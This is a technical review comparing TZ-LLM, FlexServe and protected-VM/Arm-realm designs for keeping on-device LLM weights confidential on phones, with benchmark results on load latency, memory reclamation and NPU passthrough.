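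The first-in, last-out pattern requires little new trusted code. Wang and colleagues added 62 lines to the trusted operating system for mapping the borrowed memory and 50 for changing the TrustZone settings while the phone is running. They added another 197 lines on the Linux side to obtain and return the memory. Most of the pipeline's complexity is in the inference program, where they added 1,200 lines to llama.cpp.

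### Saved start-up state and several cores

Setting up the tokenizer, which splits text into tokens, takes 1.8 seconds of the naive design's 2.3-second software start-up. The start-up produces the same result every time, so TZ-LLM saves an encrypted copy of the prepared state in flash storage and restores it for each request. This shortened TTFT by up to 36.8% once the NPU was in use. Allocating space for the KV cache and the activations takes another 0.17 seconds, which Wang and colleagues considered too small to optimize.

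TZ-LLM also removes the limit of one thread per TA. An ordinary app in the normal world, the *client application*, passes requests to the model. For every thread in the TA, the client application has a *shadow thread* that only hands over its core. When Linux schedules a shadow thread, that thread makes a secure monitor call, which switches the core to the secure world, where it continues the matching TA thread. With four shadow threads, the model can run on four cores at once.

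With this arrangement, Linux uses its existing scheduler to share the cores between the model and other apps. A compromised kernel can delay a TA thread or never run it. But the trusted operating system stores each thread's state and manages the locks that make one thread wait for another, so the kernel can't read that state or make the threads work in the wrong order.

The client application also reads the model file for the TA. It uses asynchronous requests, which let a core do other work while the storage device fetches the data.

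### How fast it was

Wang and colleagues ran TZ-LLM on an Orange Pi 5 Plus, with OpenHarmony, an open-source mobile operating system, in the normal world. The model ran on the board's four faster CPU cores and all three cores of its NPU. They tested four models with 8-bit weights: TinyLlama-1.1B (1.0 GB), Qwen2.5-3B (3.3 GB), Phi-3-3.8B (3.7 GB) and Llama-3-8B (7.9 GB). They took prompts from three existing benchmarks: UltraChat for conversations, PersonaChat for summarizing chats and DroidTask for operating a phone's apps.

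The TZ-LLM tests deliberately made memory scarce. A stress-testing program occupied between 6 and 13 GB, depending on the model, so that the program and weights together filled about 14 of the board's 16 GB and the kernel had to move a lot of data. But the tests also favored TZ-LLM by running the stress program on different cores from the model. On a busy phone, other apps would compete for the cores that clear memory and decrypt weights.

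The two baselines besides the naive design were unprotected and ran in the normal world. One loaded the model from flash storage for each request. It also overlapped loading with computation, but it could use scattered pages and had nothing to decrypt. The other started with the model already in memory.

| TZ-LLM compared with | Average TTFT on the benchmarks | Decoding speed |
|---|---|---|
| Naive secure-world design | 76.1% to 90.9% shorter | 0.9% to 23.2% faster |
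| Unprotected, loading from flash | 5.2% to 28.3% longer | 1.3% to 4.9% slower |
| Unprotected, model already in memory | 8.1% to 21.2% longer on PersonaChat and DroidTask; overhead of 2.5 to 3.7 times on UltraChat | 1.3% to 4.9% slower |

Most of the headline improvement over the naive design comes from the NPU, which alone reduced TTFT by up to 87.2%, so that improvement is a poor measure of the memory scheme. With the NPU and the saved start-up state already in place, the pipeline cut the remaining TTFT by up to 40.6%. This is still a large reduction, and without it the user would notice the delay on every cold start.

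The fairest comparison is with the unprotected system that loads from flash, since a phone without memory to spare would have to reload an unprotected model too. Compared with that system, protecting the weights increased the average wait by about 5% to a little over 25%.

A model that stays in memory starts much sooner when the prompt is short. UltraChat has the shortest prompts of the three benchmarks, so loading the weights accounts for most of the wait there. With fixed-length prompts, the overhead compared with a model kept in memory reached 8.5 times in the worst case, but it was only 13.0% to 18.9% at 512 tokens. Keeping the model in memory permanently takes up several gigabytes. The extra delay therefore comes mainly from returning that memory to other apps, and an unprotected phone that did the same would have most of the same delay.

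Decoding slows only slightly because the pipeline has finished by then and all the weights are in memory. The slowdown comes from messages between the two NPU drivers, and it was largest for TinyLlama, whose NPU jobs are short. The gain over the naive design was largest for Llama-3-8B.

People checking the code submitted with EuroSys 2026 papers were able to reproduce TZ-LLM's results. sysartifacts' *Results* lists 54 papers, of which TZ-LLM and 28 others earned all three marks, for code that is available, code that works and results that were reproduced. The experiments supplied for checking cover TTFT, decoding speed and the effect of caching, and they require the same model of board. The figures for that board are therefore trustworthy, but a phone with a faster NPU or slower storage could give a different balance.

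### Why medium-length prompts suffer most

TZ-LLM's slowdown depended strongly on prompt length, which the averages don't show. Compared with the unprotected system that loads from flash, its TTFT was 2.5% to 22.3% longer with 32-token prompts, 22.2% to 55.3% longer with 128 tokens, and 10.2% to 15.2% longer with 512 tokens.

The lower bound explains the hump. For Llama-3-8B, reading the weights takes about 4.1 seconds whatever the prompt. Clearing memory at the four-thread speed would take about 2.1 seconds, and decryption would take about 0.9 seconds, so the processor cores have roughly 3 seconds of work that the unprotected system largely avoids.

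With a very short prompt, the cores have little computation to do and finish clearing and decrypting while the storage device is still reading. With a long prompt, the NPU is busy for much more than 3 seconds, and the cores can do this work during that time. With a medium-length prompt, the cores have substantial computation of their own, and the NPU doesn't run long enough to cover the clearing and decryption. The cores become the bottleneck, and part of the time they spend on this work adds directly to the wait.

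This weakness is awkward because a 128-token prompt is roughly a hundred words, about the length of a short message with a request to answer it. An assistant that gathers context from several apps would send longer prompts, which TZ-LLM handles well.

Wang and colleagues varied the share of weights cached in memory from none to all and found that TTFT fell almost linearly as the share grew, up to a threshold. Beyond that threshold, the remaining weights already load during computation, so caching more of them reduces TTFT little further. The threshold is lower for long prompts because the NPU takes longer to process each layer. A phone maker could measure the threshold on its own hardware and cache no more than that.

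It is less clear how much of the model a real phone could keep cached. TZ-LLM lets the kernel ask for secure memory back when other apps need it, so the size of the cache depends partly on the normal world. In the caching tests, however, the cached share was preset. If someone opens the camera between two questions, the kernel might reclaim nearly all of the cache, and the phone would then have to reload most of the model before the next answer.

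Wu and colleagues object that TZ-LLM hides the time spent clearing contiguous memory but does not eliminate it. They did not test TZ-LLM itself, but they built their own pipelined TrustZone system that also used the NPU. With no background load on memory, this system started about as quickly as their alternative, but it fell behind as the load increased. That agrees with Wang and colleagues' explanation of the medium-length prompts, where the cores have no idle time in which to hide the work.

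### Models that do not use all their weights

TZ-LLM needs the entire model in secure memory by the end of prefill and keeps it there throughout decoding. The pipeline shortens the wait for the model to load, but the model still takes up 8 GB of secure memory. Other researchers have run models larger than the available memory by swapping weights in from flash storage as needed. Wang and colleagues leave combining that technique with theirs for future work.

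TZ-LLM acknowledges a related limit with *mixture-of-experts* (MoE) models. Each layer of an MoE model contains several alternative blocks of weights, called experts, and a small selector picks a few of them for each token. Because the choice depends on the text, TZ-LLM cannot predict which experts a prompt will need, so it loads them all. It also loads all of an *early-exit* model, even though such a model can stop before the last layer if an intermediate result is good enough.

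Wang and colleagues argue that the extra loading isn't wasted if later requests use those weights, but this holds only while the weights stay in memory. The penalty is probably small for a long prompt, since its many tokens are likely to use most of the experts. It would be worse for a short prompt, where reading from storage already determines the wait and an unprotected system could load only the experts that the selector picks. All four models tested use every layer in full for every token, so nobody has yet measured the penalty.

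## Second position: let the kernel manage memory that it cannot read

TZ-LLM hides most of the delay caused by the kernel clearing contiguous memory. FlexServe, the system by Wu and colleagues, doesn't need contiguous memory for the model. It puts the weights and the KV cache in ordinary 4 KB pages wherever the kernel has free space. Trusted software at EL2 blocks the kernel's access to each page by removing it from the stage-2 page table. Wu and colleagues call this software a monitor. It is separate from the secure monitor that switches between worlds, although a small part of it also runs at EL3. The inference program remains a TA in the secure world.

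### Why the kernel should keep managing the memory

When the TZASC marks a region as secure, the normal-world kernel can no longer read or write it, nor manage it by taking pages back or giving them to other apps. Only the loss of read and write access protects the model. Because the kernel can't manage the region, the phone must either leave its other apps short of memory or delay every answer.

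The kernel can manage a page of memory without reading it. To lend a page out, it needs only the page's address and a record that the page is free. To take the page back, it needs confirmation that the borrower has finished with it. FlexServe therefore leaves allocation to the kernel and removes only the kernel's access to the contents. Because the kernel already tracks how much memory every app needs, the trusted operating system doesn't have to predict demand, such as when the user will open the camera.

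A compromised kernel can still refuse to lend memory, or reclaim all of it halfway through an answer. Either action stops the assistant without exposing the model. The kernel can also count the pages it has lent, so it can probably estimate a conversation's length from the growth of the KV cache.

### Lending pages to the model

FlexServe loads weights in four steps:

1. The kernel allocates free pages, which need not be next to each other.
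2. The storage device writes the encrypted weights into them by DMA.
3. The monitor hides the pages from the kernel and from ordinary devices.
4. The TA decrypts the weights in place.

As in TZ-LLM, the kernel handles the weights only while they are encrypted, and the system overlaps these steps with computation on earlier layers. But the kernel no longer has to move other apps' data out of a particular block. If the phone has enough free pages, the kernel can hand them over as they are. Handing over 8 GB this way took just over half a second on Wu and colleagues' board, compared with 6.4 seconds for a contiguous block.

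The TA can use the hidden pages because the normal world's stage-2 table doesn't apply to secure-world software. The TA's code, stack and global variables are small enough to stay in conventional secure memory behind the TZASC, so only the weights, the KV cache and the activations need hidden pages.

Because the stage-2 table does not stop DMA, FlexServe also takes control of the SMMU away from the kernel. The monitor hides the SMMU's control registers from the kernel, so any attempt to reconfigure the SMMU causes a fault and the monitor can intervene. The monitor also hides the memory that holds the SMMU's page tables, because the kernel could otherwise bypass the registers by editing those tables directly.

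When the monitor hides a page of weights, it also removes that page from the tables of every device except the NPU. In its secure mode, the NPU can access only the hidden pages, so it cannot copy their contents to ordinary memory.

This adds privileged code, as Wang and colleagues had warned, but only a modest amount. The monitor has about 4,500 lines, including the parts that manage the stage-2 table and the SMMU.

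### Taking pages back

Decrypted weights remain in a page after the TA has finished with it, so trusted software must wipe the page before the kernel can read it. A simple system would wipe all the pages before returning any of them, but an app that needed memory urgently would then have to wait while the system wiped gigabytes, most of which the app wouldn't use for some time.

FlexServe reclaims memory asynchronously. The kernel can count pages as free before they are wiped, but each page stays hidden until it is wiped. If an app accesses a page that still holds old data, the access faults at the second stage of address translation. The monitor then wipes the page, makes it visible and lets the app continue. An app may therefore wait briefly for a single page, but never for the whole model, and it cannot read leftover weights.

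### How much to return, and which pages

Linux reclaims memory based on how the number of free pages compares with a set of thresholds. According to the Linux kernel documentation's *Physical Memory*, when free pages fall below the *low watermark*, the kernel wakes a background thread called `kswapd`, which reclaims memory until they rise above the *high watermark*. If free pages fall below the *min watermark*, a program that requests memory may have to reclaim some itself first, causing a pause that the user may notice.

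Android also has a low memory killer daemon, `lmkd`, which frees memory by closing less important apps. The Android Open Source Project's *The Android low memory killer daemon* explains that in Android 10 and later, `lmkd` can gauge the shortage from *pressure stall information*, the kernel's record of how much time programs lose waiting for resources. FlexServe connects to both mechanisms, so a shortage in the normal world triggers a request for some of the model's memory.

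The kernel determines how much memory to reclaim, but it lacks the information to choose the right pages. It usually reclaims the pages that apps have used least recently, which it identifies from marks that the processor leaves in the kernel's page tables. The TA reaches its memory through secure-world page tables, so its accesses leave no marks in the kernel's tables. Recent use would be a poor guide for weights anyway. Every answer uses all the layers in order, so when the last layer runs, the first is the least recently used, yet the next request needs it first.

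FlexServe therefore leaves the choice to the inference program, which knows what each page contains. It reorganizes the model file by layer, keeps the earliest layers in memory and releases the last ones first. TZ-LLM does the same, partly because its secure region must be contiguous. FlexServe doesn't have this constraint, so it could use a different order for models that need one. Wu and colleagues have not built this, but they suggest that it could benefit mixture-of-experts models, since the system could keep the experts that a user's requests select most often and drop the others, wherever they lie in memory.

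### Why the KV cache is more expensive to give up

The TA can return pages of weights to the kernel without saving them first, because the phone already has an encrypted copy in storage that the TA can read again later. The KV cache exists only in memory, so the TA has to save it before returning its pages or make the model process the conversation again.

By a rough estimate, recomputing KV cache takes far longer than reloading the same amount of weights. At the speeds on Wu and colleagues' board, reading and decrypting 1 GB of weights takes about 0.6 seconds. For Llama 3 8B, 1 GB of KV cache holds about 8,000 tokens. The NPU processed 128 tokens in 1.94 seconds, so recomputing 8,000 would take about two minutes.

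Phones handle the KV cache poorly even without protection. *mzCache* (2026) describes how phones that run an LLM alongside other apps respond when memory runs short. The operating system drops the weights, which it can reload from the file, and moves the KV cache into zRAM, an area of memory that holds compressed data. This frees little space because a KV cache compresses badly. If the shortage continues, Android kills the LLM's process, and the phone must reload the weights and recompute the whole cache.

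Google avoids part of this problem with AICore, the Android service that runs its Gemini Nano model. As *mzCache* notes, the service locks the weights in memory, and Android is very unlikely to kill it, though the KV cache can still be evicted. Locking the weights lets the model answer quickly, but other apps cannot use that memory.

FlexServe encrypts KV cache pages and writes them to flash storage, starting with the least recently used. This frees the memory completely and avoids recomputation, but the phone has to write the pages when it is already short of memory.

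FlexServe also allocates the KV cache in small blocks, each covering a fixed number of consecutive tokens, because the length of an answer isn't known in advance and reserving space for the longest possible one would waste memory. The blocks can go into any free pages, as in PagedAttention, which LLM server software already uses. TZ-LLM discards the KV cache after every answer, but FlexServe can keep it, so a follow-up question requires prefill only for the new text, as long as the earlier blocks are still in memory or on flash.

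### How many layers are worth keeping

Like TZ-LLM, FlexServe gains little from caching more layers once the rest can load during computation. *Zero-stall cache line* is Wu and colleagues' term for the smallest number of early layers that must be cached to reach that point.

A simplified calculation shows where the line falls. Suppose a model has *L* layers, each of which takes time *a* to load and time *c* to compute, and the first *k* are already in memory. Loading and computing start together. The last layer finishes loading after (*L* − *k*)*a*, and the model needs it after (*L* − 1)*c*. If loading a layer takes longer than computing one, the last layer is the one most likely to arrive late, so prefill runs without a pause when

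*k* ≥ *L* − (*L* − 1)*c*/*a*

On Wu and colleagues' board, loading all 32 layers of Llama-3-8B from storage takes about 3.3 seconds, and the NPU needs 1.94 seconds to compute a 128-token prompt. The formula gives 14 layers to keep, or about 3.5 GB. With a 512-token prompt, computing takes longer than loading, so keeping only the first layer is enough.

This estimate ignores competition for the processor cores, which also have to decrypt the weights. But it suggests that a phone could start promptly on short prompts with less than half of the model in memory. FlexServe sets the cutoff according to expected prompt lengths. When the kernel requests memory, FlexServe releases layers beyond the cutoff first and tries to keep those before it in memory.

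### Assistants that use several models

An assistant may use one model to plan a task and another to carry it out. TZ-LLM considers only one model, and it would be hard to extend to several. If two models shared its contiguous region, shrinking the lower one would leave a hole while the upper one was still in memory. Giving each model its own region would use up some of the eight regions that the TZASC supports, and the kernel would have to set aside a suitable block for each. FlexServe can take pages from any model and give them to another.

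Many assistants call their models in a fixed order, so FlexServe's scheduler loads the next model in the background while the current one is producing its answer. When it switches, it takes memory first from the late layers of the model that has just finished. If requests arrive in no particular order, the scheduler divides the available memory among the models according to how often the user needs each one, how long the prompts tend to be and how much memory the kernel can spare. Keeping a few early layers of several models in memory makes switching between them faster, while keeping more of one model lets that model start sooner.

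Loading the next model in advance works best if the phone has room for both models, because FlexServe cannot free any of the current model's weights until decoding finishes. The meeting assistant in Wu and colleagues' example uses Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B. At 8 bits a weight, the two need about 16 GB, which is all the memory on the test board. For a pair of that size, FlexServe can load only the early layers of the second model before the first has finished.

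With enough memory to load a whole model in advance, prefetching let FlexServe produce the first output token for a 128-token prompt 1.63 times faster on average than without it. This is close to the best case, since real assistants will often have less memory and cannot always predict which model they will need next.

### Turning translation off when the model is idle

The slowdown that discouraged Wang and colleagues from using stage-2 tables comes from address lookups. A processor core keeps recent translations in a small cache. When it needs one that isn't cached, it must search the stage-2 table as well as the kernel's own. Hiding pages makes these searches slower. One stage-2 entry can cover 2 MB or even 1 GB, but to hide a single 4 KB page inside that block from the kernel, the monitor must replace the large entry with many small ones. Both teams measured an average slowdown of between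 2% and 2.5% for ordinary programs.

FlexServe avoids this overhead when the model is not in use, with a mechanism that Wu and colleagues call *on-demand protection*. Once the TA has released all its hidden pages and the NPU, FlexServe switches stage-2 translation off. But this exposes the EL2 part of the monitor, which sits in ordinary memory and relied on the stage-2 table to keep the kernel out. A compromised kernel could then rewrite the monitor and wait for the next request.

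The EL3 part of the monitor, which runs in TrustZone's secure memory, guards against this. Before it turns translation off, it computes a hash of the EL2 part's code and data, including the stage-2 table, and stores the hash in secure memory. The hash is a short value that would almost certainly change if anyone altered even one bit. To detect changes by the kernel, the EL3 part computes the hash again when the next request arrives and compares the two before the monitor protects any new data. The check takes about three milliseconds, which users wouldn't notice because an answer takes seconds.

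A hash can reveal changes to the EL2 part but cannot stop the kernel from reading it, which is acceptable because that part contains no weights, keys or user data. The kernel must not read decrypted weights, so FlexServe can turn translation off only when none remain in the hidden pages.

*Hardware-Assisted On-Demand Hypervisor Activation for Efficient Security Critical Code Execution* (Cho, Shin and colleagues, 2016) describes OSP, an earlier system that could keep secrets in memory while its hypervisor was off. OSP used the hypervisor to isolate small, sensitive parts of apps, such as the code that handles saved passwords. When none of this code was running, OSP set the TZASC to cover the hypervisor and everything it protected, and only then turned off stage-2 translation. To restart the hypervisor, OSP turned translation on for every core before lifting the TZASC's protection, so the kernel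 could not access the protected memory at any point.

Cho and colleagues tested OSP on a board with a chip from the Samsung Galaxy S5 family. Benchmarks ran about 6.6% slower with the hypervisor on and at almost normal speed with it off. Waking the hypervisor, entering the protected environment and returning took 71 microseconds, more than half of which was spent checking that nobody had tampered with the SMMU's settings.

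OSP could protect its secrets with one TZASC region because they fitted in a fixed 128 MB block at the top of memory. FlexServe's weights may occupy two million separate pages, which the TZASC cannot cover with eight regions. So although scattered pages let FlexServe lend memory with little overhead, they also prevent it from keeping a model loaded after translation is turned off.

Two of FlexServe's features therefore conflict. Caching weights makes the next answer faster, but it keeps stage-2 translation on, as Wang and colleagues had anticipated. Wu and colleagues write that on-demand protection can remove the overhead entirely, but this is true only while nothing is cached. An assistant that keeps its early layers cached all day would slow other apps all day, though only by a couple of percent. Many phone makers would probably accept this slowdown, but TZ-LLM does not cause it.

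### Results with and without caching

Wu and colleagues compared FlexServe with the naive design and an optimized version of the naive design. The optimized version still keeps the model in contiguous memory, but it uses the NPU and overlaps loading with computation. By default, another program occupied 8 GB of the board's 16 GB of memory. The models had between 1.7 billion and 8 billion weights of 8 bits each.

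| Test | Cached weights | Average speedup over naive design | Average speedup over optimized design |
|---|---|---|---|
| One model, cold start | None | 7.15 times (at most 14.44) | 1.85 times (1.43 to 2.42) |
| Several models, random requests | Up to 4 GB | 8.84 times | 2.53 times |
| Ten agent workflows | Managed by the scheduler | 14.15 times (at most 24.30) | 2.94 times (at most 4.05) |

FlexServe's headline results are average TTFT speedups of 10.05 times over the naive design and 2.44 times over the optimized one. Both figures equal the plain average of the three rows above, so they mix cold starts with tests in which FlexServe could cache weights. They also include the agent workflows, where the measured delay was longer than a TTFT because it ran from the start of the task to the second model's first token, including the first model's entire answer.

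Much of FlexServe's 7.15-fold gain over the naive design comes from the NPU, which would benefit any design. The cold-start comparison with the optimized design is therefore the best evidence for the memory design. FlexServe's advantage there shrank as prompts grew longer, because computation then took up more of the wait.

In a separate test with 128-token prompts, other software occupied between 0 and 10 GB of memory. FlexServe was 1.87 times faster than the optimized design on average and 3.05 times faster at most, with the largest gains when memory was nearly full. FlexServe slowed noticeably only when it ran Llama-3.1-8B with a 10 GB load, because the model and the load together exceeded the board's memory and the kernel had to start moving data to storage.

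In the test with several models, FlexServe could change how much of each model it cached, while the contiguous designs could not adjust their caches. Wu and colleagues attribute this limit to contiguous memory, but contiguous memory doesn't always prevent resizing, since TZ-LLM can grow and shrink its cache for a single model. The 2.53-fold speedup therefore reflects better cache management as well as faster allocation.

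FlexServe produced its largest gains in the agent workflows. Among these, the gains were smallest when the first model wrote a long answer, as in the email and meeting assistants, because FlexServe does little to speed up decode.

Protection added little delay compared with an unprotected system that also used the NPU and loaded its weights from storage. FlexServe's TTFT was 4.41% longer on average, and its decoding was 3.01% slower (range 0.57% to 6.29%). On a phone that has to reload its model anyway, most users would not notice either difference.

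### How much better than TZ-LLM?

FlexServe's 1.85-fold advantage probably overstates its lead over TZ-LLM, which was not in the comparison. In Wu and colleagues' test of contiguous allocation, the kernel cleared about 1.2 GB per second. Wang and colleagues reached 3.8 GB per second with four threads on a board with the same chip. A contiguous design with an allocator that fast would have closed some of the gap, although the cores would still have spent time copying data.

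Both papers also measure their system against an unprotected one that loads weights from storage, which allows a rough indirect comparison. If FlexServe's average overhead of 4.41% applied at every prompt length, TZ-LLM would take about 1.2 to 1.5 times as long as FlexServe for a 128-token prompt and at most about 1.1 times as long for 512 tokens.

The tests differed enough to make these ratios uncertain. Wang and colleagues' background program kept working on the memory it occupied. Wu and colleagues designed theirs to hold memory without competing for processor time or memory bandwidth, which is a lighter load than a phone full of active apps. The inference software also differed. FlexServe relies on an NPU interface that outside programmers reverse-engineered, and Wu and colleagues expect a larger advantage with a faster NPU, because computation would then overlap with less of the time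 that contiguous allocation takes.

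## Third position: run the model in a protected virtual machine or an Arm realm

FlexServe uses software at EL2 to hide the model's memory, but it still runs the inference program as a TA in the secure world. Other researchers run that program outside the secure world, with its own small copy of Linux, in a *protected virtual machine* (pVM). A hypervisor hides the pVM's memory from the phone's main operating system. Android has supported pVMs since version 13, released in 2022. Arm has also designed *realms* for newer processors. These are virtual machines that the chip itself protects.

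### The case for leaving the secure world

A pVM can run ordinary software, so it avoids the driver problem that TZ-LLM had in the secure world. The chip maker's NPU driver and libraries work without changes, even if they are available only in compiled form. Standard inference programs such as llama.cpp work too.

A pVM can also protect the model without changes to the vendor's secure firmware. In ASGARD, the system by Moon and colleagues, the hypervisor at EL2 does all the isolation. By contrast, TZ-LLM changes the trusted operating system, and FlexServe adds code at EL3. EL3 firmware is usually proprietary, so any design that modifies it needs the vendor's cooperation.

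Companies that don't make phones have another reason to prefer pVMs. Farina, Della Corte and colleagues point out in *AnBridge* that phone makers are reluctant to let outside developers put code in the secure world, where a flaw in one TA can put the others at risk. Vendors accept few TAs, and only after lengthy testing. A pVM and Android cannot read each other's memory, so a phone maker can let an app bring its own code without vouching for it. This matters for private fine-tunes because many will belong to companies with no influence over a phone's firmware.

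### How pKVM hides a virtual machine

Android's hypervisor is the *protected kernel-based virtual machine* (pKVM), an extension of the virtualization software in Linux. According to Android's *AVF architecture*, the bootloader verifies an image that contains both the kernel and the hypervisor, then starts it at EL2. After this trusted code has set up pKVM, the kernel drops to EL1. The hypervisor stays at EL2 and no longer trusts the kernel.

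pKVM records an owner for every page of memory. At first Android, the *host*, owns everything except the hypervisor's own memory. To start a pVM, or *guest*, the host donates pages to it. The hypervisor changes the owner and removes the host's access through the host's stage-2 page table. The pages can come from anywhere in memory because the guest's own stage-2 table makes them look contiguous.

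A guest can share selected pages with the host to exchange data, or give up pages it no longer needs. The host can also take pages back without the guest's consent, but the hypervisor wipes them first. If the host reads or writes a page it has donated, the access fails and may crash the kernel, so Linux never swaps out or merges those pages.

The hypervisor also has to block indirect access to guest memory. pKVM requires an SMMU or equivalent for every device capable of DMA. It intercepts the host's calls to TrustZone because secure-world software can read normal memory, and a compromised kernel might otherwise use a TA to copy a guest's pages.

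The *Android Virtualization Framework* (AVF) supplies the rest of what a pVM needs. On the host, a program called `crosvm` allocates the guest's memory and provides virtual devices. The usual guest operating system is Microdroid, a stripped-down Android with a footprint of about 15 MB. Before the guest starts, small firmware inside the pVM verifies the guest's code and derives a secret unique to that pVM. The guest can use this secret to encrypt stored data such as a model. Linux on the host schedules each virtual processor as an ordinary thread, so the model can use several cores.

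Android counts the guest's memory as belonging to `crosvm` and, if the phone runs short, may kill that process and the model with it.

### Passing the NPU through to the guest

In plain pKVM, the host keeps all the devices, and a guest could run a model only on the processor cores. ASGARD adds *passthrough*, which lets the guest operate the NPU's registers directly and the NPU read and write the guest's memory. A handover works as follows:

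1. The guest asks the hypervisor for the NPU. The hypervisor agrees only if the guest started with permission to use it and no other guest has it.
2. The hypervisor removes the NPU's registers from the host's stage-2 table and adds them to the guest's.
3. It switches the NPU's SMMU to page tables that cover the guest's memory. No other device's tables include those pages.
4. It directs the NPU's interrupts to the guest.
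5. When the guest releases the NPU, the hypervisor resets it to clear any data left in its registers.

ASGARD prepares the SMMU tables when the guest starts, so a handover takes a small fraction of a millisecond. The hypervisor takes ownership of the SMMU and the NPU's reset registers during secure boot, before an attacker could interfere with them.

The host still controls the NPU's power and clock. The guest's driver expects to control them, so ASGARD gives it false addresses for those registers, and the driver's attempts have no effect. Moving power and clock management into the hypervisor would have added about 13,000 lines of code to the original 12,000, whereas ASGARD adds only about 2,200. Leaving this control with the host is safe on the Rockchip chip that Moon and colleagues used because the NPU and its SMMU share a power supply, so a compromised kernel cannot switch off the SMMU's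 checks and leave the NPU running.

The host also receives the NPU's interrupts before the guest does, so an attacker could forge the signal that a job has finished and make the guest continue with incomplete results. In principle, a carefully timed forgery might cause some raw weights to pass into later calculations. Moon and colleagues think extracting a whole model this way would be hard, and suggest that the hypervisor could check whether interrupts are genuine.

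ASGARD can avoid involving the secure world more easily on some chips than on others. On the Pixel 6, only the secure world can reset the AI accelerator, so ASGARD's hypervisor would have to call the trusted operating system to reset it. This would require more driver code at EL2 and could slow each handover.

Moon and colleagues also shrank the guest. They started with Microdroid's kernel and turned off 471 of its 915 configuration options, including networking and debugging. They made the inference program the only application, so the guest no longer needed command-line tools or protections between users. The image fell from 28.0 MB to 17.4 MB, of which about 5.9 MB is the NPU's drivers and runtime. It is still much larger than the trusted operating systems on two older phones, which are 0.21 MB and 1.5 MB but cannot run those drivers.

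### Grouping operations to avoid exits

When the host has to handle an event, the processor core leaves the guest and later returns to it. These *exits* are slow because the core must save one system's state and restore the other's. Each NPU interrupt causes at least one exit, and in ASGARD an interrupt took 3.7 times as long to reach the NPU driver as it did without protection.

Many interrupts occur because the NPU reaches an operator it doesn't support and has to stop and leave it to the processor cores. Most inference software works through one branch of a network at a time, so it may stop for an unsupported operator at the end of every branch. ASGARD instead runs all the NPU operators whose inputs are ready, then all the unsupported operators that are ready, and repeats this until the network is finished. This reduces the number of interrupts without changing the calculations or the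 peak memory use.

Moon and colleagues tested six networks and compared their latency with unprotected inference:

| Network | Exits, default order | Exits, grouped | Added latency, default order | Added latency, grouped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MobileNetV1 | 1 | 1 | 1.39% | unchanged |
| InceptionV3 | 10 | 10 | 2.62% | unchanged |
| SSD-MobileNetV1 | 13 | 2 | 3.47% | −1.36% |
| SSD-InceptionV2 | 18 | 10 | 2.11% | 0.85% |
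| Lite Transformer encoder | 26 | 16 | 15.16% | 6.07% |
| Lite Transformer decoder | 38 | 20 | 33.88% | 3.26% |

SSD-MobileNetV1, which detects objects in images, ran 1.36% faster with protection than without it. The unprotected version apparently kept the default order, so it still switched between the NPU and the cores as often as before. Grouping would probably speed up the unprotected version too, and the protected version would then be slightly slower.

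All six networks were tiny by LLM standards. The guest had 512 MB of memory and one virtual processor. The Lite Transformer decoder, the closest of the six to an LLM, used about 23 MB, and Llama-3-8B needs roughly 350 times as much. The test generated only one step of output from the decoder.

Grouping would help an LLM less, because grouping relies on parallel branches and an LLM's layers mostly run in sequence. But exits would also matter less, because reading 8 GB of weights for each token takes much longer than the exits would. The decoder's results suggest that each exit took a few hundredths of a millisecond, so even 100 exits per token would add only a few milliseconds. On this rough estimate, passthrough should suit LLMs well, but Moon and colleagues did not test an LLM.

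*AttestLLM* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) uses a virtualization-based enclave with LLMs of up to 15 billion weights to stop resellers from running unauthorized models on a device. The enclave checks sampled layers for a hidden watermark. The model itself runs in the normal world, so the enclave does not keep its weights secret.

### Moving an existing app's AI code

An Android app's AI code may not work unchanged in a pVM, even though a pVM runs ordinary Linux drivers. The heavy computation is usually in *native code*, compiled for the processor, while the rest of the app is in Java or Kotlin. Native code uses the *Java Native Interface* (JNI) to read and change Java objects, but these objects stay on the host when the native code moves into a pVM. Farina and colleagues found that about 36% of the native functions access Java objects in TensorFlow Lite, a popular library for running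 models on phones.

Their system, AnBridge, leaves the Java objects in the Android app. The developer replaces the standard JNI header file with a substitute and recompiles the native code for the pVM. Each JNI call then goes to a service in the app, which performs it and returns the result. Android's normal message channel carries at most 40 KB at a time, so AnBridge opens a separate connection for larger transfers.

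Farina and colleagues tested AnBridge on a Pixel 7 Pro with a 250 MB pVM. A small transfer took about 0.2 milliseconds, and opening the connection for a large one added about 0.8 milliseconds. When native code made one high-level request for more than 40 KB, AnBridge increased the time to download data over the network by 2% to 5% and the time to display an image by about 14%. When the code fetched a download in many 8 KB pieces, the overhead rose to between 24% and 31%, because every piece required another trip to the host.

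They also built two sample apps. One recognized food in photos with a 146 KB model, which took 2.6 milliseconds per image in the pVM and 2.5 outside it. The other checked comments before publication with a 26 MB model, which took 410 milliseconds in the pVM and 407 outside it. Loading that model took 765 milliseconds instead of 207, but only on first use. Predicting the user's eating habits took 0.8 milliseconds instead of 0.3, a large proportional increase because the calculation was so short.

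An LLM would pass little data through this bridge. A conversation of 8,000 tokens is about 32 KB of English text, and users would not notice a delay of 0.2 milliseconds per output token.

Loading the model is a bigger problem. AVF's standard virtual disk delivered 74 MB per second in these tests, compared with up to 742 MB per second for an ordinary Android app. At that speed, an 8 GB model would take 108 seconds to load from the virtual disk. AnBridge reached 167 MB per second by reading the file through the app, but loading the same model would still take 48 seconds. The test phone ran Android 14, and later versions may be faster.

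Much of the delay comes from how data enters a pVM. The host cannot write to the guest's private memory, so it puts the data in a shared area and the guest copies it out. A pVM could probably avoid the copy as TZ-LLM and FlexServe do, by sharing empty pages with the host until the encrypted weights are in place. Neither ASGARD nor AnBridge tested this for a multi-gigabyte model.

### Realms and the four worlds

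A pVM relies on a hypervisor in the normal world for protection, and secure-world software can still read the pVM's memory. Arm's *Confidential Compute Architecture* (CCA), an extension of Armv9-A, removes both weaknesses by adding two worlds to TrustZone's normal and secure worlds. Realms run in the *realm world*, and only the monitor at EL3 runs in the *root world*.

Each page of memory belongs to one world. On every access, a hardware *granule protection check* compares the page's world with that of the software or device making the request. Normal-world software can access only normal memory. Secure-world and realm-world software can each access their own memory and normal memory, but not each other's. The root world can access everything. Like the TZASC, this check blocks a compromised kernel from protected memory in hardware, but it works page by page, so the protected memory doesn't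 have to be contiguous.

The normal-world hypervisor still allocates memory and processor time to realms, but it must do so through a small trusted program called the *Realm Management Monitor* (RMM). The RMM runs at EL2 in the realm world and prevents the hypervisor from reading a realm. Moon and colleagues say that CCA also encrypts realm memory, which protects the weights from someone who taps the memory chips. They expect ASGARD's NPU passthrough to work with realms if the RMM takes over the hypervisor's role.

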